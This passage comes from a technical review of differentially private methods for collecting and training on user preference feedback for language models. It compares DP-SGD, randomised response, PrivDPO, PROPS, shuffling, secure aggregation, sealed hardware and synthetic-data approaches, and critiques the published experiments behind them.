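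Catal and colleagues found a much smaller loss of quality. Perplexity rose slightly, but the private models solved about as many programming problems as the non-private ones. The models could already program before fine-tuning, so noise added during fine-tuning could do less harm. With only six models, the statistical test could detect a change only if all six moved in the same direction, so it might have missed a modest loss.

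VaultGemma, which was trained privately from the start, scored lower than Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without privacy. It scored 11% compared with 40% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 52% compared with 71% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Perplexity can miss factual errors. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They asked it to write articles and had another model check each claim. On recent AI topics that were new to GPT-J, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently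 learned nothing useful about these topics. On science topics, the private models often had better perplexity than the non-private one but still made more false claims.

The researchers suggest that the noise flattens the model's predictions. A model that has not learned a fact well spreads its probability over more words, including wrong ones, and still outputs one of them. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge.

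They also tested how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it, by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact was repeated between 1 and 60 times per pass for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those repeated 900 times in all. These numbers don't apply directly to a company with millions of entries, because the invented facts amounted to only 580 sentences per pass and the company could use less noise for the same ε. But a warning about lithium and shaking would still need to appear in many users' feedback before a private model learned it, and few users take lithium.

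### Preference training with DP-AdamW

Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the size of each parameter's steps using running averages of past gradients. A private version computes these averages from gradients that already contain noise, so by the post-processing property this causes no further privacy loss. The noise inflates the average of the squared gradients by a known amount, which the algorithm can subtract.

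Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, used such an optimiser, DP-AdamW, for training on preference pairs. They scored the trained models' responses to 300 prompts with a separate reward model. These are the scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO:

| ε | DP-AdamW | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
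| 1 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| No privacy | 1.87 | 1.65 |

DP-AdamW did better than DP-SGD from ε = 2 upwards, and from ε = 3 it matched training without privacy. Using PPO instead of DPO gave slightly lower scores in most settings. The model scored lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 0, where it can learn nothing from the data, so a company with a privacy budget of ε = 1 would have done better to skip the private stage.

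There are two reasons to doubt these figures. First, the algorithm Chen and colleagues describe clips the average gradient of the batch, not each example's gradient, and then adds noise of σC. One example could change the direction of the whole average, so the noise would have to hide the entire batch instead of one example's contribution. Across 8 billion parameters, that noise would be about 90,000σ times as long as the signal, and it is hard to see how the model could learn anything. The software may well have clipped each example separately, but then the written algorithm doesn't match the experiment. Second, the description of the accounting is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues explain in their analysis that the moments accountant, a standard tool, does not directly apply to the way they sample, but they list it as the method used in their experiments.

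The paper does not test whether the models memorised any text. When training has several stages, such as imitation followed by DPO, each stage that uses Ingrid's entry adds to her total ε, so Chen and colleagues propose giving each stage a separate part of the data.

### The raw log remains

DP-SGD protects Ingrid from strangers who use the finished model, even if they obtain its parameters. But the collector still holds every raw conversation, and anyone with access to the log can read her message.

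She also has to trust the company to run the algorithm correctly. Her phone can flip her rating using software that outsiders could inspect, but the company clips gradients and adds noise on its own computers. Mistakes in sampling or clipping aren't obvious from the model's answers. Google researchers describe tools for auditing and deploying privately tuned models in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026). These tools can help a careful company find its own errors, but they run in the cloud, where the data already are.

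The guarantee applies to one training run. If the company trains a new model on the same log every month at ε = 8, Ingrid's total ε after a year is up to 96 by basic composition. Reusing a stored randomised rating adds nothing to her total. Trial runs also add to it if they influence the final model. Charles and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose the clipping limit by looking at the data, which the reported ε does not account for.

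## Experiments on preference data: randomised ratings against DP-SGD

Three recent papers compare language models trained on randomised ratings with models trained using DP-SGD on the same data. In all three, the randomised ratings usually give the better model, often at a much smaller ε. The comparison is partly unfair to DP-SGD, because randomising the ratings leaves the text unprotected and the DP-SGD runs used poorly suited settings.

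### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues designed PrivDPO, a private version of DPO that protects only the rating. A DPO training step pushes the two responses apart with strength ψ = σ(−z), where z is the score gap in favour of the preferred response. If the user had preferred the other response, the step would push the opposite way with strength 1 − ψ, which is the same as pushing the original way with strength ψ − 1. The prompt and the two responses determine everything else about the step, so randomising the strength, a single number, is enough to hide the rating, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter.

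PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

These average to ψ, so the training steps are right on average. The opposite rating gives the same two steps with their probabilities swapped, so neither step is more than e^ε times as likely under one rating as under the other.

The program multiplies the pair's loss by the new value divided by ψ. At the start of training, ψ is ½ for every pair, so at ε = 1 the multiplier is 2.16 about 73% of the time and −2.16 otherwise. The multiplication adds almost nothing to the training time.

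The main tests used Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 conversations in which a person chose between two responses. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which training favoured the response the person chose, so guessing would score 50%. Reward margin is the average of z.

| Method | ε | Reward accuracy | Reward margin |
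|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomised response | 0.5 | 58.6% | 0.040 |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 59.4% | 0.154 |
| Plain randomised response | 1 | 60.3% | 0.109 |
| PrivDPO | 1 | 63.6% | 0.316 |
| DP-SGD (separate test) | 16 | 55% | 0.01 |
| DPO without privacy | – | 64.8% | 0.393 |

Jiang and colleagues ran most settings only once. In preliminary runs with other random seeds, accuracy varied by about 1%, so PrivDPO's lead of 3.3 points at ε = 1 is probably real, but its lead of 0.8 points at ε = 0.5 may not be. With the same model at ε = 1, PrivDPO led by less than a point on the other two datasets, with an accuracy of 67.1% against 66.2% on Reddit summaries and 70.8% against 70.4% on UltraFeedback.

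The margins differ far more than the accuracies. This fits the earlier theory, in which uncorrected flips shrink the gap between two scores but usually leave the right response with the higher score. For weak preferences, the theory predicts that 46% of the gap remains at ε = 1 and 24% at ε = 0.5. Plain randomised response kept only 28% and 10% of the non-private margin. The gap shrinks more for strong preferences than for weak ones, which may explain part of the difference.

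The researchers also had GPT-4.1 compare the models' written responses at ε = 0.5. On Anthropic-HH, the Qwen model trained with PrivDPO won 69.6% of comparisons against plain randomised response and 48.7% against ordinary DPO. Across three small models and three datasets, PrivDPO's win rate against ordinary DPO ranged from 40.2% to 49.6%.

Larger models did better under the noise. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's accuracy was 59.4% with 3 billion parameters, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion, while plain randomised response never exceeded 59.1%. No non-private accuracies are available for the larger models, so how much accuracy they lost to privacy is unknown.

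### The same updates from a flip on the phone

Plain randomised response is a weak opponent, because here the company trains on the flipped ratings as if they were true. The corrected loss from earlier removes this bias. With the flip rate q = 1/(1 + e^ε), its weights are

a = (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) = e^ε/(e^ε − 1) for the reported rating

b = −q/(1 − 2q) = −1/(e^ε − 1) for the opposite rating

and a + b = 1. A true rating gives a push of ψ and a reversed one gives ψ − 1. If Ingrid's phone sends her true rating, the corrected push is

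aψ + b(ψ − 1) = (a + b)ψ − b = ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1)

If the phone flips it, the two losses change places:

a(ψ − 1) + bψ = (a + b)ψ − a = ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1)

These are PrivDPO's two values. The phone sends the true rating with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so the probabilities match too. Over one pass through the data, PrivDPO and randomised response with the corrected loss are therefore equally likely to produce any given model.

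PrivDPO's gain is therefore measured against uncorrected flipping. Jiang and colleagues do not compare it with the corrected loss or cite the work that introduced that loss for DPO. They write that removing the bias takes more than "a simple post-processing of the flipped preferences", but the algebra shows that post-processing is enough, because the company needs only the reported rating, the flip rate and the text. Chowdhury and colleagues had already found that the corrected loss produced better responses than ordinary DPO and label smoothing when ratings were noisy, including with Llama-2-7B.

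This makes PrivDPO's results more useful for local privacy, because they also show how randomised response with the corrected loss performs on models of up to 32 billion parameters. As published, PrivDPO leaves the true ratings with the company and protects them only from someone who sees the trained model or its checkpoints. Moving the flip to Ingrid's phone would also hide her rating from the company, without lowering model quality. A second pass through the data would then not increase ε, because the company would reuse the stored flip, whereas PrivDPO draws new randomness on each pass and so doubles its ε with a second one.

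The equivalence also means that PrivDPO requires users to trust the company but adds as much noise as if they did not. Theory suggests that a trusted company could protect only the ratings with much less noise. None of these experiments tests such a method on a language model.

Jiang and colleagues include two other unbiased methods, Duchi's mechanism and the Piecewise mechanism. Both assume that changing a rating could move ψ anywhere between −1 and 1, so they add more noise than necessary. At ε = 1, Duchi's mechanism always outputs 2.16 or −2.16, about twice the size of PrivDPO's values early in training. It reached 59.5% accuracy on Anthropic-HH with the Qwen model, slightly below plain randomised response, which shows that an unbiased method can do worse than a biased one if it is noisy enough.

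### PROPS

Teku and colleagues try to make better use of randomised ratings by using a partly trained model to help label the response pairs. Their method, PROPS, first randomises every rating and splits the pairs into two halves. The company trains a model with DPO on the first half. It then uses this model to predict which response is better in each pair of the second half, combines the prediction with the randomised rating, and continues training on the combined labels. The predictions cause no further privacy loss, because the model was trained only on randomised ratings.

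To combine the two, PROPS gives each a weight of ln((1 − e)/e), where e is its error rate. The company knows the error rate of the ratings. It estimates the model's error rate from how often the model disagrees with them. But when only two sources vote, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement. PROPS therefore uses whichever source makes fewer mistakes and ignores the other, as Teku and colleagues show in an appendix. They also measured how often the model was wrong:

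| ε | Flipped ratings | Model's errors | Labels used in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 41.3% | The model's |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 40.2% | The ratings |
| 1 | 26.9% | 36.6% | The ratings |
| 2 | 11.9% | 36.2% | The ratings |

At ε = 0.5 and above, PROPS trained on the same kind of labels as plain randomised response. Yet in one setting at ε = 0.5, it won or tied 86.2% of its comparisons with plain randomised response. If these error rates are typical, better labels can't explain that result, but splitting the training into two stages might.

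At ε = 0.1, the model trained on its own predictions, and the second group of users affected only the estimate of its error rate. That estimate is very unreliable because the calculation divides the rate of disagreement by 1 − 2q, which is about 0.05, making any random error 20 times larger. With 500 pairs, the typical error is about 45 percentage points. The reported estimate of 42.1% is close to the true 41.3%, but this must be partly luck unless the estimate is an average of many runs.

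The experiments used three small models with between 355 million and one billion parameters. Training used at most 2,000 pairs, and GPT-4 judged responses to 100 test prompts. These are the shares of comparisons that PROPS won or tied at ε = 0.1:

| Opponent | Dataset | Pythia-1B | GPT2-Large | GPT2-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomised response | AlpacaEval | 52.2% | 46.8% | 55.4% |
| Plain randomised response | Truthy-DPO | 66.4% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
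| DP-SGD | Anthropic-HH | – | 54.8% | 59.6% |
| DP-SGD | Truthy-DPO | – | 68.2% | 81.0% |

These figures count ties as wins for PROPS, so the break-even point is above 50%. In a separate comparison of two-stage and three-stage PROPS, 9% to 18% of results were ties. If the share was similar here, PROPS lost about as often as it won on AlpacaEval, or more often. The Truthy-DPO results are clearer but follow no steady pattern. With GPT2-Medium, PROPS's rate against plain randomised response fell from 72.2% at ε = 0.1 to 46.4% at ε = 1.

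Jiang and colleagues also object that PROPS first fine-tunes on part of the data without privacy. On Truthy-DPO, that part was 15% of the pairs. The stated guarantee does not cover this step.

### Rankings of several responses

An app could also ask a user to rank several responses to the same prompt. A full ranking contains more information than a single choice, so hiding it takes more noise. In *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the device uses the ranking privately and sends only a list of the top half of the responses.

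With eight responses, the simplest method sends eight randomised bits, one for each response, showing whether it is in the top four. Moving one response within the ranking changes at most two bits, because if one response enters the top four, another must leave. Each bit therefore gets half the privacy budget, and at ε = 1 the phone flips each bit with probability 0.38.

The rank-aware method chooses four responses together. It gives the response at rank r a weight of 4.5 − r, which is 3.5 for the best and −3.5 for the worst. The phone then picks a group of four with probability proportional to

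exp( (ε/4) · sum of the four weights )

The true top four is the most likely group, and groups that differ from it only near the middle are almost as likely. Working out the sums for ε = 1 gives these chances that the phone reports a response in the wrong half:

| True rank | Rank-aware method | Separate randomised bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1st or 8th | 27% | 38% |
| 2nd or 7th | 33% | 38% |
| 3rd or 6th | 39% | 38% |
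| 4th or 5th | 46% | 38% |

The average error is about 36%, hardly lower than with separate bits, but the errors fall in different places. Confusing the fourth- and fifth-best responses does little harm, because they are probably about equally good. Reporting the best response as bad would train the model in the wrong direction.

The company trains on the result with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response. Chen, Yu and colleagues averaged the trained model's win rates on four tests against the same model before preference training:

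| Model | ε | Separate bits | Rank-aware method | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 | 48.0% | 51.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 1 | 51.1% | 52.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 3 | 57.1% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 84.0% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 84.7% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 85.8% | 86.7% | 87.1% |

The improvement is small but seems real. The rank-aware method did better with all three random seeds tried for Mistral-7B at ε = 1. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the differences in weight within the top and bottom halves. They did not test a corrected loss with the separate bits, but the same correction would work there because the KTO loss is linear in the label.

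At ε = 0.5, the phone flips 44% of the separate bits, and by the earlier rule the 479,000 labels are worth about 7,400 true ones. Mistral-7B's win rate nevertheless fell by only three points. One likely reason is that a reward model, not people, scored all the responses. Its judgements follow a consistent pattern that a capable model can learn from a few thousand examples. People disagree with one another and with themselves, so noise would probably do more harm with human ratings.

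The guarantee covers the position of one response in one list. If the whole ranking changes, the worst-case ε for both methods is four times as large, so a stated ε of 1 becomes 4. Ten such lists from one user would bring the total to 40, though few chatbot users would rank eight responses even once.

### Answers to a values survey

Qi and colleagues tested randomised response on answers to the World Values Survey. They took 94 questions, worded each in 20 ways, and trained models to predict a group's median answer. The table shows each method's best result with Qwen3.5-9B. The error is the average distance from the median as a fraction of the answer scale.

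| Method | Error | ε at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | – |
| Randomised response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 513 |

The exponential mechanism chooses an answer at random, favouring those that more people gave.

At ε = 16, randomised response is effectively training without privacy. For a question with four options, the chance of changing a label is about 3 in ten million, so with 1,500 training examples the method almost certainly changed none. Its slightly lower error than training without privacy must come from chance variation between runs, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The results at lower budgets are more informative. Randomised response improved quickly up to about ε = 10 and had the lowest error for most budgets.

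Rewording the questions probably helped the published method, which randomises the label of each training example separately, so the same median gets 20 independent draws. At ε = 1 with four options, the true median would appear in about nine or ten of the 20 copies and each wrong answer in three or four. A model or an attacker can easily average out this noise. By basic composition, the privacy budget for one question's median is ε = 20, not 1.

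Because the researchers randomise the median and not each person's answer, the stated ε limits what the model reveals about the group's typical answer. One respondent would rarely change a median, which gives her some protection in practice. But in the worst case, her answer could determine the median for every question, and the formal privacy budget for all her answers would be ε multiplied by the number of training examples.

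### Small batches for DP-SGD

All three DP-SGD comparisons used small batches, which dilute the noise less than large ones do. Jiang and colleagues used 64 examples per batch, Qi and colleagues 32, and Teku and colleagues two or four. By contrast, Ramesh and colleagues used 4,096 in their experiments on factual errors.

Jiang and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.37 to about three billion parameters. With a batch of 64, the noise in each step was about 320 times the size of the largest possible signal. Unsurprisingly, the model learned almost nothing, and changing the clipping limit from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference. A batch of 4,096 would have reduced the ratio to about 5, and also using LoRA to train only ten million added parameters would have reduced it to about 0.3.

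With batches that large, one pass through Anthropic-HH would take only about 40 steps, so each step would have to be much bigger. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) found that private fine-tuning of GPT-2 worked best with a large batch and a high learning rate. Jiang and colleagues kept the learning rate of ordinary DPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷, in all their experiments. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate for DP-SGD that was 50 times the rate they used for the other methods.

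The choice of optimiser may matter too, as the DP-AdamW results of Chen, Tang and colleagues suggest, although the doubts about their clipping remain.

The DP-SGD baseline for PROPS is harder to interpret. The noise formula given by Teku and colleagues puts σ at about 68 when ε = 0.1. If they added this noise to all 355 million parameters of GPT2-Medium, the norm of the noise would be more than 300,000 times that of the largest possible signal. A model trained with that much noise should write nonsense, yet the DP-SGD model beat PROPS in about 40% of the comparisons on Anthropic-HH. Perhaps the software added less noise than the formula implies, or perhaps both models wrote so badly that GPT-4 could barely tell which was better.

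DP-SGD has practical drawbacks that better settings would not remove. Jiang and colleagues found that it took six times as long as ordinary DPO. Clipping each example's gradient separately also prevented them from dividing the model between processors in the usual way, and they ran out of memory with models larger than three billion parameters.

These experiments do not show how well DP-SGD can learn from preferences. A fair test would require tuning the batch size, learning rate and number of trained parameters for each method.

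### Equal ε, unequal protection

Even a well-tuned comparison would have a deeper problem, because ε covers different information in each method. In randomised response, it limits what anyone can learn about Ingrid's rating, whereas in DP-SGD it limits what the model reveals about her whole entry, including her prompt and both drafts.

| | Randomised response, ε = 1 | DP-SGD, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
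| Highest certainty about her rating, from even odds | 73% | Above 99.99% |
| Highest chance that one answer contains her ten-digit number, if a model trained without her entry has a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ | No limit | About 0.09%, plus δ |
| Protection from the company | Rating only, if her phone flips it | None |

At the same ε, DP-SGD protects the rating just as well as randomising it does, and it also protects the text. If DP-SGD then produces a worse model, some of the loss in quality comes from protecting the text.

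Jiang and colleagues present their DP-SGD run as a check under a different kind of guarantee. Qi and colleagues also warn that the same ε need not mean the same protection. In their study, ε refers to a group's median answer for randomised response, one person's answer for the exponential mechanism, and a training example for DP-SGD, so a graph with ε on the horizontal axis puts three different guarantees on one scale.

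The choice of method depends on what is private. If the prompts and responses are public, randomised response is the better choice. For a feedback log such as the one with Ingrid's message, randomised ratings alone are not enough at any ε, no matter how good the resulting model is.

### Whose preferences the data contain

None of these studies used a log of ordinary users' feedback. Anthropic-HH and the Reddit summaries contain choices that people made for research. AI systems supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and in the lists of eight responses. These datasets have a clear choice for every prompt. In a real log, most responses have no rating, a few users give many of the ratings, and people press thumbs down for reasons unrelated to the answer. Language models or reward models also did most of the evaluation, so the reported win rates depend on how those models rate responses, which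 may differ from what users want.

Averages over a whole test set can also hide a loss for people with unusual preferences. None of the studies reports how well its models served particular groups of users, but some of the effects on these groups follow from the methods.

Randomised response flips everyone's ratings at the same rate, but a small group has fewer ratings over which the errors can cancel. If 1,000 ratings come from people who ask about lithium, they carry about as much information as 210 true ratings at ε = 1 and 60 at ε = 0.5. A company may then be able to learn what most users like but not what this group needs.

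PROPS can override a minority's ratings. When it estimates that the model is more reliable than the ratings, it replaces every rating in the second half of the data with the model's prediction. If the model had not yet learned that shaking can be a warning sign, it might rank Ingrid's first draft higher, and PROPS would then train on that prediction instead of her rating.

Qi and colleagues also trained models on opinion polls from different countries. With large privacy budgets, the models gave their most likely answer an average probability of 0.75, although the most popular answer among people had a share of only 0.58. Under strong privacy, the models' figure fell below 0.51, which Qi and colleagues describe as better preserving the diversity of responses. But randomised response creates variety whether or not people disagree. Suppose 90% of people choose one of four answers, 8% choose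 another, and 1% choose each of the other two. At ε = 1, the reports would be split about 45%, 20%, 18% and 18%. A model trained on them without correction would greatly overstate the two rarest views.

The evidence on DP-SGD comes from data other than preference data. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) cites earlier work on face recognition in which privacy reduced accuracy more for minority groups than for others. Its experiments confirmed that DP-SGD makes ordinary training less fair. When training focused on the worst-served group, however, adding privacy improved fairness on four of five datasets. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) traces most of the harm to clipping. Clipping shortens long gradients more than short ones, which changes the direction of their sum and reduces the influence of groups whose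 examples produce long gradients. An existing algorithm that restores the direction reduced the harm from privacy for every group and narrowed the differences between groups.

A model trained without privacy can also favour the majority. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) cites research on recommendation systems in which combining users' feedback amplified the majority's preferences. To measure how much privacy itself disadvantages a minority, researchers would have to train models on the same ratings with and without it and compare the results for each group.

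## Collecting feedback without either raw logs or fully local noise

Several designs fall between letting a company read every conversation and having each phone add enough noise to hide its user's answers. Some are nearly as accurate as using a trusted collector, but don't show the company who said what. Others leave the raw log with the company but keep users' text away from the model that writes the responses.

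| Design | What the device sends | Whom the user must trust | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | A lightly randomised rating | A middle party that hides who sent what | It has to stay out of the report |
| Secure aggregation | A number disguised by random masks | The cryptography, and enough honest phones | It stays on the phone |
| Sealed hardware | The encrypted conversation | The chip maker and those who check the code | A program reads it inside the hardware and releases only noisy totals |
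| Polls over candidate texts | A randomised vote for the closest candidate | Nobody, if the phone adds enough noise | It stays on the phone |
| Private synthetic pairs | Everything | The company | The company keeps it but trains the chatbot on invented text |
| Private reward model | Everything | The company | The reward model learns from it with added noise |

### Shuffling the reports

*Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which each phone randomises its answer and encrypts it so that only the company can read it. The phone sends this report to an intermediary called a shuffler, which removes the senders' identities, puts the reports in random order and passes them on, so the company cannot tell who sent which one. If the shuffler and the company secretly cooperate, the noise each phone added still protects its user.

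Mixing helps because other users' reports hide Ingrid's. Suppose each phone uses a local budget of ε₀. Whatever another user's true answer, their report has a probability of e^(−ε₀) of acting as a "clone", distributed as if it came from a thumbs up or a thumbs down with equal chance. At ε₀ = 2, 100,000 users produce about 13,500 clones. The number of clones on each side varies by about 58 by chance, so one thumbs down from Ingrid is hard to detect.

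Feldman and colleagues prove that n shuffled reports satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε ≤ ln( 1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · ( 8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n ) )

provided that ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). With 100,000 users and δ = 10⁻⁶, this allows ε₀ up to about 6. At ε₀ = 2, the first fraction is 0.762 and the bracket after it is 0.269, so the central ε is at most ln(1.205), or about 0.19.

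This bound covers every kind of locally private report. For randomised response, the later paper *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2022) lowers it to about 0.14. That is still higher than necessary for a single thumbs up or down. A shuffled batch of one-bit reports reveals only the number of thumbs up, and calculating ε directly from the random spread of that number gives about 0.024.

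Without a shuffler, the phones would have to flip 45% of ratings to reach ε = 0.19. The standard error for 100,000 users would then be 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.21 with the shuffler. Training would need about 116 times as many ratings as it would with unflipped ones, compared with 1.7 times with the shuffler.

Shuffling also helps people who rate often, because it prevents the company from linking their reports. Fifty ratings at a local ε of 2 add up to a total ε of 100. If each rating goes into a separate shuffled batch of 100,000, the direct calculation gives a total ε of about 1.2, with δ adding up to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

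If the company controlled some of the accounts, it could remove their reports and weaken this protection by leaving Ingrid with a smaller crowd. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* gives an example with 600,000 users in which ε rises from 1 to 7.2 when 10% of them collude with the company. The jump is this large because 7.2 is the largest ε₀ that the theorem allows for 600,000 users, so removing any reports takes the example outside the theorem's range and leaves only the local guarantee. The case worked out above is far from that limit, so losing 10% of the users raises the bound only from 0.19 to 0.20, and losing half raises it to 0.25.

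### When the rating travels with the words

The theorem requires the phone to randomise the whole report. If the phone sends Ingrid's conversation unchanged beside a randomised rating, nobody else's phone could have produced the same report, so it has no clones. Removing her account name doesn't help when her name and phone number are in the prompt. Shuffling adds no protection for the rating, because it arrives attached to text that identifies her. At ε₀ = 2, an observer who starts at even odds can still become 88% sure of her true rating, the same as without a shuffler.

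The phone could send the rating alone. The company could then count thumbs up and down, but it couldn't train a reward model, because that requires data on what each rating was about.

Shuffling works better when many people compare the same two prepared responses, because each report then needs to contain only the pair's number and the randomised choice. Ingrid is hidden among the people who rated the same pair. With 10,000 of them, the general bound at ε₀ = 2 is about 0.5, but with 1,000 the theorem no longer applies at that ε₀. A company therefore loses the benefit if it spreads its questions over too many pairs.

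### Adding up reports the server cannot read

Secure aggregation lets the server compute a sum without access to the individual numbers. In a simple version, each pair of phones shares a secret random number, which one phone adds to its report and the other subtracts. Each report then looks random by itself, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all the reports together.

The exact sum can still reveal a rating to someone who knows all the others, so the phones need to add noise. Each phone can add very little, because the combined noise only has to hide any one person's rating in the total. The resulting count is about as accurate as a trusted collector's.

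The same method could train a model. Ingrid's phone would compute a clipped gradient from her prompt, both drafts and her rating, then send it under a mask. The noise would again match what a trusted collector would add. Her text would stay on the phone, but a company that generated the drafts on its own servers would also have to delete its copy. A phone could handle a reward model with 4,000 trainable weights far more easily than a model with a billion.

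Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a service that combines cryptographic aggregation with protected hardware so that Google can obtain only anonymised totals. Google uses it to measure how well safety classifiers on Android phones catch threats, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of the announcement, *Google Research — Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026). Each phone contributes a few numbers about how a classifier performed, which is more like counting ratings than training a chatbot.

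### Reading the text inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that the server's operator cannot read it, and it produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running. A phone can check this proof before allowing the program to decrypt anything.

Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, announced Google's system for analysing user data this way. Google has since applied it to the Recorder app on its Pixel phones, to learn what people use the app's AI features for. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* and slides that the team presented at USENIX in 2026 describe the process:

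1. The phone decides what to upload and encrypts it, along with a list of the processing steps it permits.
2. Inside the protected hardware, a language model reads each transcript and gives it a label, such as "reminder" or "business meeting".
3. The hardware counts the labels, limits how much each user can add to the counts, and adds noise.
4. Only the noisy counts leave the hardware.

The slides show a transcript containing a phone number, an email address and a street address. The analyst can ask the language model any question but sees only the counts. A label that very few users share, such as "alien encounter" in the slides, does not appear in the results. The step that discovers labels has an ε of 1, covering everything one user contributes.

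This could solve the problem of rare complaints. A model inside the hardware could read Ingrid's conversation and label it "missed a health risk". Noise would be added only once, to the total, so it would hide a few such complaints rather than hundreds. The company would learn that its chatbot misses drug warnings and could write training examples about them without seeing Ingrid's message. The company would not learn how her two drafts differed.

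Ingrid has to trust the chip, the program and the people who check it. Google has published the code so that outsiders can inspect it. Even when memory is encrypted, an administrator may be able to see which part of it the program accesses. For example, if each complaint has its own counter, the location of the change reveals the label.

Touching every counter for every upload hides which counter the upload changes, but it can be slow. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy* estimates that this would take about 270 days with 100 million users and 100 million possible items. Its own algorithms take 16 hours or less, and they add dummy entries to the data so that the pattern of memory access does not expose users. For a menu of 32 complaints, touching every counter would be fast enough.

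### Asking phones which invented message is closest

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a way to learn about text without collecting it. Apple wanted realistic emails to improve features such as summaries. A language model first writes many emails on different topics, without access to any real ones. One such email might read, "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" Apple then converts each invented email into an embedding that captures features such as topic, language and length.

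Apple sends these embeddings to a small number of phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone computes the embeddings of a few recent emails, finds the invented email with the closest embedding, and reports its choice with noise. Apple adds up the reports and keeps the invented emails chosen most often. It can then write variations of them, perhaps replacing tennis with football, and poll phones again.

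The phone only has to choose from a numbered list of candidates, which turns free text into frequency estimation, so all the methods for randomising a choice from a list apply. Even without noise, a vote among 1,024 candidates can carry at most ten bits, too few to encode a ten-digit phone number.

The list also determines what Apple can learn. If 100,000 phones voted at ε = 1, a candidate would receive about 98 votes on average, with a standard error of about 600, so only very popular candidates would stand out. At ε = 4, the value Apple gave for emojis, the standard error would be about 90 votes. Apple uses similar polls to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emojis, and says that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. The post does not state an ε for either use.

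If a phone compared Ingrid's message with Apple's candidate emails, the closest match might be a polite request for a medical appointment. Training on that email could not teach a model her name, number or prescription, because the email was written without access to them. It also could not teach the model that lithium and shaking hands call for a warning, unless a candidate mentioned both and enough phones chose it. To collect a preference, each candidate would also have to include the two responses being compared, which makes close matches harder to find.

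At the time of the post, Apple was using the method for email features in test versions of its software. It also planned to extend the Genmoji polls to Writing Tools, Visual Intelligence and its image tools. Its privacy page, *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, now states more broadly that when people share analytics, Apple may collect aggregated trends about the content Apple Intelligence processes. The 2025 post does not report how much the synthetic emails improved any model.

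### Learning tastes from real pairs and applying them to invented ones

Gao and Yang's DPPrefSyn, from *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, creates whole synthetic preference pairs. A trusted company must hold the real log, but the final chatbot never trains on it.

1. The company computes an embedding of the prompt with each response, then subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. The difference describes what the user liked. A private procedure compresses it from 1,024 numbers to 20, and another sorts the pairs into five groups with similar tastes.
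2. For each group, the company trains a simple linear reward model with DP-SGD.
3. A language model writes five responses to each of a large set of public prompts. The company picks one of the groups at random, in proportion to its size, and uses that group's reward model to score the responses. The highest and lowest become the preferred and rejected response, unless their scores are too close.

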